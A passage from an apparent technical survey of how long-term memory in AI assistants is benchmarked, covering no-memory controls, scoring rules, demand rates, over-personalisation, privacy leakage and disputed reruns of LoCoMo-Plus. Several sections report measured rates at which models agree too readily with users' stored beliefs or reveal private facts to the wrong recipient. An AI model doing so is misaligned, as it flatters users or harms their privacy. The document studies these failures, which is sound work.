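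MemAudit shows that a score can be misleading without this control. An assistant with no memory completed 1,549 of MemAudit's 1,550 tasks, as many as the assistant with A-Mem. Task completion therefore did not distinguish the two assistants, although their scores for reconstructing facts about the users were very different.

Both runs need the same instructions. *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory* (Yuan, Su and Yao, 2026) compared answers to LoCoMo questions with and without memory, but its no-memory prompt told the model to say when it lacked the information, while its prompt with memory told the model to try its best anyway. The difference matters little for a question about Caroline's support group, because a model can hardly guess the answer. On an indirect probe, however, the no-memory instruction could prevent lucky passes and make *g* look too low.

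Goyal and Ray prevented lucky guesses by using random codes as answers. That works for fact recall, but not for implicit constraints. To test whether a model connects an allergy to almond flour, a benchmark has to name a real allergen instead of a code, and the model could mention that allergen by chance.

A no-memory control is also useful for commercial assistants that don't reveal what they retrieved. Rearranging the formula gives

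*r* = (*A* − *g*) / (*p* − *g*)

Suppose an assistant passes 31% of the probes normally, 10% with its memory switched off, and 80% when the tester pastes the fact beside the message. The estimate of *r* is then 0.21 / 0.70, so the right memory reached the model about 30% of the time. The estimate is rough because it relies on the same assumptions as before.

### Which stored form counts as a hit

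Target recall also depends on what counts as finding the cue. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined NEMORI, a memory system that turns conversations into written episodes. NEMORI's target recall on LoCoMo could reasonably be reported as either 68.8% or 16.2%. The episodes it retrieved were written from turns that included all the relevant ones for 68.8% of questions, but the text the model read contained all the relevant turns verbatim for only 16.2%.

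*Same Ranking, Different Winner* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, May 2026) studied this problem. A system might store three records from the same turn: the user's remark about the allergy and the notes "has a tree-nut allergy" and "is careful about food". The paper compared three rules for giving credit. "Raw" accepts only the original turn, "Canonical" accepts only records that the system derived from it, and "Source" accepts both. Panthi and Abdelfattah rescored the same saved search results under each rule, so only the scoring rule changed.

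Switching from Raw to Canonical changed the score on 83.4% to 94.0% of queries, depending on the search method and benchmark. The table shows the effect on two memory systems. The measure, nDCG, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the right record appears nearer the top of the list.

| | Raw | Source | Canonical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 on LoCoMo | 0.275 | 0.663 | 0.617 |
| MemoryOS on LoCoMo | 0.434 | 0.579 | 0.409 |
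| Mem0 on LongMemEval-S | 0.567 | 0.717 | 0.435 |
| MemoryOS on LongMemEval-S | 0.231 | 0.812 | 0.730 |

On LoCoMo, MemoryOS beats Mem0 under Raw but loses under the other two rules. On LongMemEval-S, the reverse happens. The choice of rule can also change a design decision. In one comparison using keyword search, storing at most one fact per turn did better under Raw, while storing up to five did better under Source.

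Source and Canonical can give credit for a note that comes from the right turn but omits the answer. This weakens the argument that they are fairer because a good note is as useful to the model as the original sentence. Panthi and Abdelfattah used a majority vote of five language models to check 1,902 cases in which the search missed the original turn but earned credit for a derived record. Only 29.2% of those records fully supported the answer, 39.6% partly supported it, and 31.2% didn't support it at all. People had checked the marking scheme on only 115 cases, but the models agreed with them well.

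This choice affects the diagnosis as well as the score. If a note saying "is careful about food" counts as finding the allergy, recommending macarons looks like the model's error, even though the note doesn't mention nuts. If only the original turn counts, a correct warning based on a note that records the allergy looks like a lucky pass and inflates *g*.

Panthi and Abdelfattah recommend giving credit to the form that the deployed system uses, and reporting whether another rule would change the winner. None of the 11 papers they examined specified which derived records earned credit. InMind avoids most of the problem because its judge checks the text given to the model for the fact itself, in any wording specific enough to act on. The drawback is that the result depends on a judge.

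### Other benchmarks, other faults

Searching is also the main difficulty on LoCoMo's direct questions, though a much smaller one. Li, Yang and colleagues found that accuracy was about 93% when the episodes NEMORI retrieved covered all the evidence. Yuan and colleagues tested nine combinations of storage and search and attributed failures on 11% to 46% of the questions to retrieval, depending on the combination. The model answered wrongly despite having relevant evidence on only 4% to 8% of the questions. Their retrieval failures include cases in which the stored record lacked the necessary detail, so some of them are writing failures.

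The pattern reverses when the hard part is deciding what to do with a memory. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether memories make an assistant too ready to agree with the user. For Mem0, A-Mem and LightMem, 61–62% of the errors came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. The stage at which errors occur also depends on the system. When a memory conflicted with other evidence, 74.1% of A-Mem's errors came after retrieval, while 95.7% of LightMem's came from failing to retrieve the memory.

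InMind's diagnosis therefore can't be used to explain failures on LoCoMo-Plus. Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on that benchmark with the whole conversation available, so a failed search didn't cause its errors. Rerunning the 401 probes with each cue beside its probe would show whether the model failed to find the cues or failed to connect them to the probes. This would take little compute, since each prompt would be only a few lines long.

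### How far to trust InMind's numbers

GPT-5-mini both wrote and judged the replies. A model may be lenient towards its own writing, and Li and colleagues call the lack of an independent judge their most important methodological gap. They argue that any such bias would affect all the runs, so it couldn't create the difference between 84.0% and 16.0%. That seems right for the main result, but the argument is less reassuring for comparisons among the memory systems, whose application scores differ by only a few points.

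The small number of items also limits those comparisons, because a single item changes a score by 0.8 points. When HippoRAG 2 switched to the larger embedding model, its target recall rose from one probe to three, but its passes fell from 11 to 7. Nearly all of those passes came from replies written without the fact, so the drop doesn't measure HippoRAG 2's memory.

Outside health and safety, some items are debatable. In one, a user who has accepted a job at Google later asks whether Apple shares are a good investment, and the reply should mention a possible conflict of interest. Many careful advisers wouldn't think of that for an ordinary new employee, so a system that leaves it out hasn't necessarily forgotten the job.

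InMind doesn't penalise needless warnings, so the 68.8% doesn't measure how often an always-visible profile would cause them. Such a profile may well encourage them, since the model reads about the nut allergy before every reply, even when the user only asks how to boil rice.

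## Testing whether a model leaves irrelevant or outdated memories alone

InMind and LoCoMo-Plus can't detect an assistant that brings up the past too often, because all their implicit probes call for bringing it up. To count misfires, or replies that bring up the past needlessly, researchers need test messages that don't call for it.

*RealCompanion* (Behnam, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines a demand rate, π, as the share of messages that need something from earlier. A system that always brings up the past is wrong on the remaining 1 − π. If every probe in a benchmark needs the past, π is 1 and this system is never wrong. LoCoMo's adversarial questions don't test whether a system brings up the past unnecessarily, because they still ask about the past and only test whether the system admits that it has no answer.

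The exam example from earlier sections can provide the missing probes. In every row below, the user has said they are preparing for an exam and want few distractions.

| Why the memory doesn't apply | Later message | A failing reply |
|---|---|---|
| It is irrelevant | "How do I patch a bicycle tyre?" | Offers a quick fix so that the user can get back to revising |
| It concerns someone else | "My brother wants a new series. Any ideas?" | Suggests that the brother wait until after the exam |
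| The setting is wrong | "Write a birthday message to my aunt." | Tells the aunt about the user's exam |
| It is out of date | "I sat my last paper yesterday. Should I start that new series?" | Advises waiting |
| It holds in only one situation | "What should I listen to at the gym?" | Recommends silence, to avoid distractions |

### How often real messages need the past

RealCompanion, released in October 2026, contains ten users' conversations with an AI companion, an app that people chat with as they would with a friend. Each user's conversations span 36 to 120 days, and the dataset has 27,218 messages in total, including 12,795 from the users. All ten agreed to the release. The chat probes are real messages from these users, reworded to protect their privacy.

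Behnam and colleagues drew three samples of messages, each for a different purpose:

- A random sample of 1,169 messages shows how often people need the past. Only 40 of them did.
- A search through the remaining messages found 364 more that need the past, which gives enough cases to study what systems do with them.
- A control sample of 434 messages that open a new session needs nothing from earlier.

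Each label comes with a record of how Behnam and colleagues' software reached it, so a reader who disagrees can find the step that went wrong. First, a language model names what the message refers to and where that information would be. In one example, a user calls someone named Julian their "exact standard", and the model concludes that Julian is a person in the user's life. The software then looks for matching records, checks them against the original conversation and drops any that fail. In this example, it keeps an earlier mention of a crush on Julian and a remark about his smile and hugs. Next, the software uses fixed rules to sort the item by type, a model writes a reference reply using only the listed evidence, and a final check compares the two.

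In the random sample, 3.4% of messages (95% confidence interval 2.5% to 4.6%) depended on something outside the current thread. Excluding cases where the thing the user meant was still visible on screen lowers the figure to 1.3%. When a message relied on earlier ones, the furthest was a median of 2,157 messages back.

An average can easily hide such rare needs. Behnam and colleagues tested a "search" that returns the five latest messages. Over all the chat probes with listed evidence, it found a needed message 95.9% of the time, because most replies depend on what someone has just said. On the probes that need the distant past, it succeeded 2.2% of the time. Keyword search with BM25 did far worse over all the probes, at 23.6%, but far better on those that need the distant past, at 24.8%.

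The same problem affects experiments that measure how much memory improves replies. If γ₁ is the gain on messages that need the past and γ₀ the gain on those that don't, the average gain is

Δ = πγ₁ + (1 − π)γ₀

Giving the model the recorded evidence instead of the last three messages raised the average score on the random sample by 0.108 on a scale from 0 to 2. Only 3.4% of messages needed memory (π = 0.034), and the gain was 0.125 on those messages (γ₁) and 0.107 on the rest (γ₀), so about 96% of the average gain came from messages that needed no memory. The recorded evidence includes the recent messages that a good reply uses, so it helps even when the reply needs nothing older. A developer who reported the full 0.108 as the benefit of long-term memory would therefore greatly overstate that benefit.

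### Right about one time in four

A low demand rate also makes it hard for a system to use its memory only when it should. Suppose a system catches 90% of the messages that need the past and misfires on 10% of the rest. Of 1,000 messages, 34 need the past, and the system brings it up correctly for about 31 of them. It also brings it up for about 97 of the other 966. Only about 24% of its uses of memory are right, or one in four. If *r* is the share of needed cases it catches and *f* its misfire rate, then

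share of uses that are right = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

The table gives this share for a system that catches 90% of the needed cases.

| Messages that need the past | Misfires on 10% of the rest | Misfires on 3% | Misfires on 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (LoCoMo-Plus, InMind) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3.4% (RealCompanion) | 24% | 51% | 76% |
| 1.3% (RealCompanion, stricter count) | 11% | 28% | 54% |

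A benchmark with equal numbers of both kinds of message would make the same system look right 90% of the time. A designer can still use any convenient mix by measuring *r* and *f* separately and then putting a realistic π into the formula. Measuring a small *f* takes many probes, though. Estimating a misfire rate of 3% to within one percentage point requires about 1,100 messages that call for nothing from the past.

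A system that is right one time in four makes about three needless mentions for every useful one. That ratio may be acceptable for allergy warnings, but it is poor for remarks about the user's love of mangoes. A single misfire rate for all memories hides this difference, so it would help to report the rate separately for safety-relevant facts. Irrelevant memories also annoy users only when they affect the reply, so a system can search its records before every message, provided that the model ignores what it doesn't need.

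### What makes a model reach for the past

Behnam and colleagues tested whether software could tell when a message needs information from the past. One detector was a language model that read the message and the three before it. They measured how often it ranked a random message that needed past information above a random one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. The detector scored between 0.53 and 0.60, depending on how they defined the two groups. At its chosen threshold, it caught 6 of the 40 messages that needed past information and wrongly flagged 40 others. This means 13% of the messages it flagged were correct, compared with 3.4% for flagging at random.

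A simpler detector, based on shared words, scored 0.546 on real messages. It scored 0.696 on written questions about the same histories, where it had to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Written questions share more words with their evidence, so a detector tuned on them will probably perform worse in conversation.

The researchers also varied what the model read before each message and had a judge mark whether the reply brought up the past. The table gives the percentage of replies that did.

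| What the model read besides the message | 120 messages that refer to nothing earlier | 404 messages that need the past |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The three preceding messages | 46.7 | 34.7 |
| The messages recorded as evidence | 29.2 | 69.8 |
| The ten preceding messages | 54.2 | 47.5 |
| Ten messages found by BM25, headed "retrieved memories" | 60.8 | 62.4 |
| The same ten, headed "earlier messages from this chat" | 50.8 | 48.5 |

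When the messages were headed "retrieved memories", the model brought up the past almost equally often whether or not the user's message needed it. The 29.2% for recorded evidence is lower partly because the model had less to bring up, since the record can list only recent messages when the user's message refers to nothing earlier.

These misfires are less serious than the word suggests, because the judge counted any specific detail about the past that was not in the message being answered, whether or not it was correct. Even a reply that mentions something the user said two messages ago counts, though few users would mind. A designer who wants to measure intrusive replies should count only details from outside the current conversation.

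The heading seems to matter a good deal. The model used the past more under the heading "retrieved memories" than under the neutral one, by 10 points when the message referred to nothing earlier, 11 on session openers and 14 when the message needed the past. It was readier to use memories but hardly better at choosing when. However, the order of the messages may explain part of the difference, because they were sorted by search score under "retrieved memories" and by time under the neutral heading. All the replies came from one model, Gemini 3 Flash. Developers can easily repeat the test on their own system by changing only the heading.

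### How far RealCompanion generalises

Ten people are too few to establish how often users in general rely on earlier information. Two of them supply 73% of the messages, and three have no messages in the data that depend on earlier information. People rely on it more often the longer they use an assistant, so 3.4% will be too high for occasional users and may be too low for someone who has used the same assistant for years. People also use a companion app mostly to chat. Someone who asks an assistant to plan meals or book travel might rely on earlier information much more often.

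Language models made most of the labels. The checking steps can remove a link to the past but never add one, so the 3.4% is more likely to be too low than too high. An audit found that in 25.8% of items, the first step's written reason did not justify where it had placed the information. But a second judge rejected only 7 of the 1,533 reference replies in the finished items.

A model also reworded every message to hide the users' identities, which may have changed the vocabulary that keyword search relies on. The rewording did more damage to a separate set of about 3,300 written questions, because it changed facts in the messages after a model had written some of the questions. Even after repairs, an auditing model found faults in the content of 28.8% of these questions.

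For implicit constraints, the biggest limitation is in the first labelling step, which looks for something that the message refers to. "Should I start that new series?" doesn't refer to the exam, so RealCompanion would probably label it as needing no memory and then count a reply that mentions the exam as a misfire. The 3.4% is therefore mainly an estimate of how often people allude to the past. Nobody has yet measured how often an unmentioned fact should change the reply.

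### Memories that have nothing to do with the message

Other benchmarks are designed to provoke inappropriate uses of memory. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) study over-personalisation, the use of personal information where it is unnecessary or unwelcome. They created 1,700 test items for 20 users from LoCoMo's conversations, treating one speaker as the user and the other as the assistant. Of these items, 418 call for no personal information. Most of the 418 concern subjects far from the user's interests, and 100 are "baiting" questions that sound related to the user but aren't. Another 400 items test whether the assistant agrees with false or one-sided statements, including claims about conversations that never happened. The remaining 882 test whether it keeps giving similar replies to different questions.

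GPT-4o-mini scored 83.1 out of 100 without memory, 56.0 with ordinary retrieval, and between 40.5 and 46.3 with three more elaborate memory systems. On questions far from the user's interests, its score fell from 99.9 without memory to 77.6 with retrieval and 38.0 with MemU, a system that writes summaries of the user. The memory systems returned stored entries even when none were relevant.

The scores without memory show that the memories caused the misfires, but they are a ceiling that no useful system should be expected to match, since a model can't bring up what it has never read. Hu, Long and colleagues therefore also ran LoCoMo's ordinary questions, on which MemU beat plain retrieval by 56.8% to 48.7%. Mem0 scored only 6.1% on those questions, while Fu and colleagues got 80.3% with a newer model. Something probably went wrong with the Mem0 set-up here, so its OP-Bench score deserves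 little weight.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model uses stored facts about the user only when it should. The model reads a list of 4 to 16 facts and then a request. In 200 items, the facts come from a different area of life than the request and should not affect the reply. Another 200 test whether a stored belief makes the model agree with the user too readily, and in the remaining 100 the model needs the facts to reply well. Across 18 models, the median failure rates were 53% on items with irrelevant facts, 98% on items with stored beliefs and 16.5% on items where the facts were needed.

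Pulipaka and colleagues searched for requests on which models fail and counted an item as failed if any of three replies went wrong, so the first two rates don't estimate how often assistants fail in everyday use. If failures were independent, a 53% failure rate per item would correspond to about 22% per reply. The researchers tested useful facts with one reply each, so the third rate isn't directly comparable with the first two.

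GPT-5.2 failed on 4% of the irrelevant-fact items and 23% of the useful-fact items, while Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 18% and 2%. GPT-4o failed on 13% of the irrelevant-fact items and failed to use the fact in 53% of the useful-fact items. It would rank above Claude Opus 4.5 on a benchmark with only irrelevant-fact items and below it on one with only useful-fact items.

A stricter search keeps out irrelevant facts but also withholds useful ones. Pulipaka and colleagues passed a fact to the model only if its embedding was similar enough to the request. Raising the cosine similarity threshold from 0 to 0.6 cut failures on irrelevant facts from 50% to 0%, but raised failures on useful facts from 20% to 97%, as the model seldom received any useful facts at that setting. Having another language model choose the facts gave more balanced results, with 31% failures on irrelevant facts and 27% on useful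 ones. Wang and colleagues found that replies respected earlier constraints better as the search returned more pieces of text, up to a point, and then got worse.

The trade-off is especially awkward for implicit constraints. A remark about an exam can be relevant to a question about a TV series, yet no more similar to it than to many questions where the exam is irrelevant. Any similarity threshold that keeps the exam out of the reply about the bicycle tyre is therefore likely to keep it out of the reply about the series too.

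### The right fact in the wrong letter

A memory can be relevant to the user and still not belong in a message to someone else. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave models a profile of a user who likes, for example, jokes, emojis and a nickname, then asked for formal messages to recipients such as a tax official or a bank's loan officer. Such a message may use bold type but should not include jokes. Human annotators decided which preferences suit which message, and the researchers removed debatable cases. The benchmark combines 10 users, 39 tasks and 5 preferences per user, for a total of 1,950 decisions.

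The misapplication rate is the share of unsuitable preferences that the model applied anyway. Behnam and colleagues took their misfire rate from this measure. The appropriate application rate is the share of suitable preferences that the model applied. The table gives both rates in per cent, first with a prompt modelled on ChatGPT's and then with an added instruction to apply only the preferences that suit the task.

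| | Misapplied | Rightly applied | Misapplied, with instruction | Rightly applied, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5 | 88.7 | 12.8 | 84.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2 | 87.6 | 40.7 | 84.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0 | 87.9 | 14.0 | 84.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0 | 87.3 | 21.5 | 86.6 |

With the ordinary prompt, Gemini 3 Pro applied unsuitable preferences almost as often as suitable ones, even though every model could list all the target preferences when asked. Yoon and colleagues correctly conclude that instructions alone don't fully fix the problem, but the sentence added to the prompt brought a large improvement and lowered Gemini's rate of applying suitable preferences by less than four points. Much of the original failure therefore came from how the model interpreted its instructions. The added sentence also describes almost exactly what the test measures, so it may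 help less in ordinary use, where the model also has to judge facts, moods and expired plans.

The consequences are more serious when the memory is private. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) builds on the idea of contextual integrity, which holds that whether sharing a fact is appropriate depends on the recipient and the purpose. A doctor may need to know about a user's medication, while a landlord does not. The benchmark has 10 invented users, each with about 147 facts and about 45 tasks that involve writing to someone.

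GPT-5 labelled which facts each task needs and which a model should not reveal, judging from the viewpoints of a person who guards their privacy closely, a pragmatist and someone unconcerned about privacy. Mireshghallah and colleagues kept only the labels on which all three agreed. They then measured the share of facts that a model wrongly revealed at least once across all tasks, with five attempts at each. A separate completeness score is the share of needed facts that the model included.

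| | Facts wrongly revealed at least once (%) | Needed facts included (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5 | 25.1 | 56.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 69.1 | 57.6 |

GPT-4o revealed the fewest private facts, partly because it included the least information overall. GPT-5 revealed far fewer private facts than Qwen3-32B while including nearly as many needed ones, so withholding private facts doesn't have to conflict with including needed ones.

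Counting a fact as revealed after a single slip is reasonable for privacy, because nobody can take back a disclosure, but it makes the score depend on how many replies the tester collects. If a fact slips into a reply with probability *p*, the chance of at least one slip in *n* replies is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A fact with a 1% chance per reply has about a 33% chance of slipping out over 40 replies. GPT-5's rate rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40, and to 25.1% with five attempts at each task. Scores from papers that use different numbers of attempts therefore aren't comparable.

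The labels are a weak point because a model, GPT-5, made them and was also one of the models tested. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that a large part of the released dataset has empty labels and that many of the memories make sense only alongside others in the same profile, so it used PersistBench for its main experiments.

### Preferences that have changed

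An outdated memory is harder to handle than an irrelevant one because it concerns the right subject, so a search will return it. In LongMemEval's questions about changed facts, the user states the new fact outright. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests changes that the user only implies. In its example, a user enjoys Socratic discussion, in which the assistant replies with probing questions. The user then becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct advice, but never says so. Later, the user asks whether it is better to be respected or liked.

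Li, Paranjape and colleagues released the benchmark in April 2026 and revised it in November. It has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation averaging about 163,000 tokens. Software decides when a life event changes a user's preferences, and language models then write conversations to match. For each question, the model chooses among five replies. If the preference has changed, one wrong reply fits the old preference. The researchers kept only questions that five models got wrong when they saw the reply options but not the history. Some of those five, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, were also tested on the benchmark.

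On HorizonBench, the best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose the correct reply 52.8% of the time, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. When models were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the old one 29.2% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected if errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. All 25 models exceeded 25%, so the tendency is real, but it is small, and most errors went to preferences the user had never held. Accuracy was only 2.7 points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so choosing old preferences is only one of many reasons the test is hard.

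A smaller experiment gives clearer evidence about updating. For 200 questions, the researchers gave two newer models only the relevant conversations, typically about 5,300 tokens. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0%, compared with 28.5% with the full history, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 58.0%, compared with 63.5%. Adding one sentence in which the user states the change raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 22 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 11. Finding the right conversations was therefore not the main obstacle. The models had read about the promotion but didn't conclude that the user now wanted direct advice.

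Searching the history instead of supplying all of it lowered scores. On changed preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% with the full history and 42.2% with ten turns chosen by BM25. BM25 found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while picking turns at random found it for 22.1%. As in InMind, the remark that matters doesn't resemble the later message.

The expected answer is debatable, since many chief executives still enjoy Socratic discussion. Three annotators read the old preference and the user's account of the event for 60 questions. The majority chose the expected new preference in 86.7% of them, and all three chose it in 70.0%. That is good agreement for a matter of taste, but for about one question in eight, most annotators did not choose the benchmark's answer.

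HorizonBench also includes a survey that followed 160 people for 13 weeks and had them rate six related preferences before and after an event they had planned. Only 17.5% of the events changed preferences by the study's standard, which required between two and five of the six ratings to move by at least three points on a seven-point scale. After most events, an assistant would therefore do better to keep the old preference. HorizonBench's software follows this rate when it generates events, but 59% of the final questions are about changed preferences. A developer who tuned an assistant only on those questions could teach it to assume that every new job or house move changes what the user likes. The questions about unchanged preferences help guard against this if the developer checks the scores for both kinds. In real use, an assistant can often avoid the problem by asking the user whether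 a preference has changed.

### Preferences that hold in only one situation

A preference can also be current but not apply to every situation. For example, a user may want blunt criticism of their code but gentle comments on their poems. *CUPID* (2025) tests this with 756 histories in which simulated users make requests in different situations and reveal what they want through feedback over several turns. The model then receives a new request and must infer which preference applies. None of the ten models reached 50% precision or 65% recall. Much of what they inferred did not apply to the situation (low precision), and they also missed things that did (low recall).

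An average over all requests can hide the fact that a system applies every preference everywhere. A designer can prevent this by writing the requests in pairs and giving a point only when the system gets both right. For the user above, one request would be about code and the other about a poem. A system that is always blunt or never blunt fails every pair. One that is blunt at random with probability *q* passes *q*(1 − *q*) of the pairs on average, which is at most a quarter. The same scoring works for the exam example, with "Should I start that new series?" asked once before the last exam paper and once after it.

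## Running systems and comparing their scores

How a team runs a benchmark can affect the scores as much as which system it tests. On LoCoMo-Plus, one team reported 21.70% and another 37.7% for the same model, using the same conversations and the same judge.

### The published scores

Li and colleagues ran 17 set-ups on both parts of LoCoMo-Plus: LoCoMo's original questions and the 401 implicit constraints. In eleven set-ups, a model read the whole conversation. In three, GPT-4o read the five pieces of dialogue that a search ranked most similar to the probe. In the other three, GPT-4o used a memory system, either A-Mem, Mem0 or SeCom, the last of which divides conversations into segments and compresses them. The table gives the scores for nine of the 17 set-ups, in per cent.

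| | LoCoMo questions | Implicit constraints | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, full context | 71.78 | 26.06 | 45.72 |
| GPT-4o, full context | 62.99 | 21.05 | 41.94 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, full context | 63.45 | 19.24 | 44.21 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, full context | 42.20 | 10.82 | 31.38 |
| GPT-4o with A-Mem | 59.64 | 17.20 | 42.44 |
| GPT-4o with Mem0 | 57.24 | 15.80 | 41.44 |
| GPT-4o with SeCom | 57.53 | 14.90 | 42.63 |
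| GPT-4o with search (text-embedding-large) | 45.32 | 15.55 | 29.77 |
| GPT-4o with search (text-embedding-ada-002) | 37.38 | 13.91 | 23.47 |

GPT-4o scored higher on both kinds of item when given the whole conversation than when using any search or memory system. Every set-up scored far lower on the implicit constraints, and Li and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from the task itself rather than any particular design.

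### What the gap measures

The gap is the difference between two percentages that come from different items and different grading rules, since only factual answers can earn partial credit. A designer could shrink the gap just by writing harder factual questions.

A small gap also doesn't mean that a system is good. The search with text-embedding-ada-002 had the smallest gap in the table but did poorly on both tasks, and a system that failed every item would have no gap.

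Even the choice of factual questions changes which system has the larger gap. With the adversarial questions included, Mem0's gap is slightly smaller than that of full-context GPT-4o. *T-Mem* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves those questions out, which raises Mem0's gap to 49.14 points and GPT-4o's only to 45.09. The paper reports a gap of 5.45 points for its own memory system, T-Mem, which scored 80.26% on LoCoMo and 74.81% on the implicit constraints. However, GPT-4o-mini answered the LoCoMo questions and the stronger GPT-4o answered the implicit probes, so the change of model may explain part of the smaller gap.

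InMind pairs direct and indirect questions, so the difference between a system's scores on the two types is much easier to interpret than the corresponding difference on LoCoMo-Plus. On LoCoMo-Plus, it makes more sense to compare systems on the implicit score alone.

### Shi's reruns

In October 2026, Shi ran the released LoCoMo-Plus code and got very different results.

| | Published score | Shi's rerun |
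|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, full context | 21.05 | 44.8 (58 items) |
| gpt-4.1-mini, full context, Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | – | 44.9 |
| gpt-4.1-mini, full context, gpt-4.1-mini as judge | 21.70 | 37.7 |
| T-Mem, with its own prompts | 74.81 | 51.9 |

The 58 items in the first row are every seventh item in the benchmark. A sample this small has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, but even the low end, 32%, is well above 21.05%. The 21.70% in the third row comes from *JustMem* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which used it as a baseline for its own memory system.

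The full-context results may differ because the released code adds an instruction to the implicit items. If Shi's runs included this instruction and the published runs did not, it could account for much of the difference, as a one-sentence reminder did on PrefEval. This would also fit with two teams independently getting about 21%. Both results could then be right, with 21% measuring what GPT-4o does without the instruction and 45% what it does when told to look for a connection.

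The published score of 21.05% also can't be a simple count of passes over all 401 items, because it would equal 84.4 passes. *PreCoMem* (2026), which presents another memory system, describes LoCoMo-Plus scores as averages over repeated judgments. Li and colleagues' paper does not give a number of runs.

T-Mem's result fell instead of rising. Shi used the models named in the paper, but the released code differs from the paper's description. It retrieves ten scenes from the conversation instead of five, and it combines search rankings with a different constant. Shi also found text from the test in the prompt that T-Mem gives a model to write search aids for each memory. The prompt's examples include the cues of two LoCoMo-Plus items and text from others. Three of T-Mem's five authors also worked on LoCoMo-Plus.

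Leaving out the affected items and two similar ones lowered the rerun score only from 51.9% to 51.6%, so the model did not gain much by recognising those items. But examples taken from the benchmark may also teach the model what kind of connection earns credit on it. That would help on all 401 items, and this check can't detect it.

Shi has a competing method, Madeleine, and benefits if T-Mem's score is too high. But the full-context reruns work against that interest, because Madeleine's 52.4% looks far less impressive beside 44.9% than beside 21.05%. Shi's paper does not include an explanation from the teams whose figures it disputes, so the causes of the differences remain unclear until someone without a competing system repeats the runs.

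Papers continue to use the published baselines. *PreCoMem* reports 22.4% with GPT-4o and counts this as beating full-context GPT-4o, based on the published score of 21.05%. If *PreCoMem*'s set-up resembles the one Shi ran, full-context GPT-4o scores about 22 points higher than *PreCoMem*.

### Four ways to reach a dissimilar cue

T-Mem, HyperMem, JustMem and Madeleine take different approaches to finding a cue that does not resemble the probe.

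When **T-Mem** stores a memory, it tries to predict what might later make that memory relevant. A language model divides the conversation into scenes, extracts individual facts, and writes "triggers" for both. The most important kind here is the Horizon trigger, which describes a future situation in which the scene would matter. For the exam scene, it might be "deciding how to spend free evenings", which is much closer to a question about a TV series than the scene itself is. When a new message matches a trigger, T-Mem gives the answering model the original scene.

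In Guo and colleagues' tests, removing the Horizon triggers lowered T-Mem's score on the implicit constraints from 74.81% to 62.34% but barely changed its LoCoMo score (80.26% to 80.18%). A developer who tested only on LoCoMo would have had no reason to keep the triggers. The triggers take a lot of computation, since building the whole memory took about 969 model calls and 1.56 million tokens per conversation. Connections that the model fails to predict also get no trigger.

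**HyperMem**, by Yue, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *HyperMem*, groups related memories. A language model splits the conversation into episodes, assigns each episode to one or more topics, and extracts facts. A "hyperedge" joins all the episodes on a topic, where an ordinary link would join only two. HyperMem then shifts each memory's embedding towards those of its groups:

**h**′ = **h** + *λ* Σ **h**ₑ

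Here **h** is the memory's own embedding, each **h**ₑ is a weighted average over one group the memory belongs to, and *λ* is 0.5. If the exam remark shares a topic with episodes about evenings at home, its embedding moves a little closer to theirs. The search goes down from topics to episodes to facts.

Yue and colleagues designed HyperMem for facts scattered over many sessions and report a score of 92.73% on LoCoMo. Its success on implicit constraints seems to depend mostly on how much it retrieves. In Shi's tests, HyperMem scored 52.9% when it gave the answering model 7,817 tokens per probe, and 9.5% when Shi cut this to 541 tokens.

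**JustMem** stores short "cards", each with one fact and a link to the original session. A planning model reads each new message and chooses how to search. LOOKUP searches with the message as written, COMPOSE adds up to two rewritten versions, and REPLAY goes back to the original conversation for details the cards may have lost. In all three, a second model reranks the results by how well they match the original message.

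Chen and colleagues report 62.59% on the implicit constraints and suggest that the broader search helps. But they tested the system's parts separately only on LoCoMo and LongMemEval, so it isn't clear which part helps it find a cue that differs in meaning from the message. The reranking should make such cues harder to find. When Shi added a similar reranker to Madeleine, the score fell from 52.4% to 40.9%, because the reranker favours memories that match the message and these cues don't. Shi reran JustMem's full-context baseline but not JustMem itself.

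JustMem takes about 53,000 tokens to build per LoCoMo conversation, compared with 1.19 million for A-Mem in the same tests. The results table may misname one baseline. It lists "MemOS" as the strongest baseline on LoCoMo-Plus, at 31.67%, but gives it the LoCoMo score that the paper reports elsewhere for MemoryOS, a different system.

**Madeleine**, Shi's trained search, changes what counts as relevant. Its training pairs come from simulated lives, in which an earlier remark affects something the person says much later. In one example, someone is putting every spare dollar towards a sailboat, and later mentions having sold their car. Shi trained an embedding model on about 91,000 such pairs. In theory, this training teaches the model the pointwise mutual information of a message *q* and a memory *m*:

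PMI(*q*; *m*) = log [*p*(*m* | *q*) / *p*(*m*)]

If remarks about saving for a boat are four times as common among people who later sell their car as among people in general, the PMI is log 4, even if the remarks and the sale are described in very different words. The value is based on people's lives as a language model depicts them, so Madeleine may miss connections specific to a culture or person.

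Madeleine adds the learned score to the ordinary similarity score:

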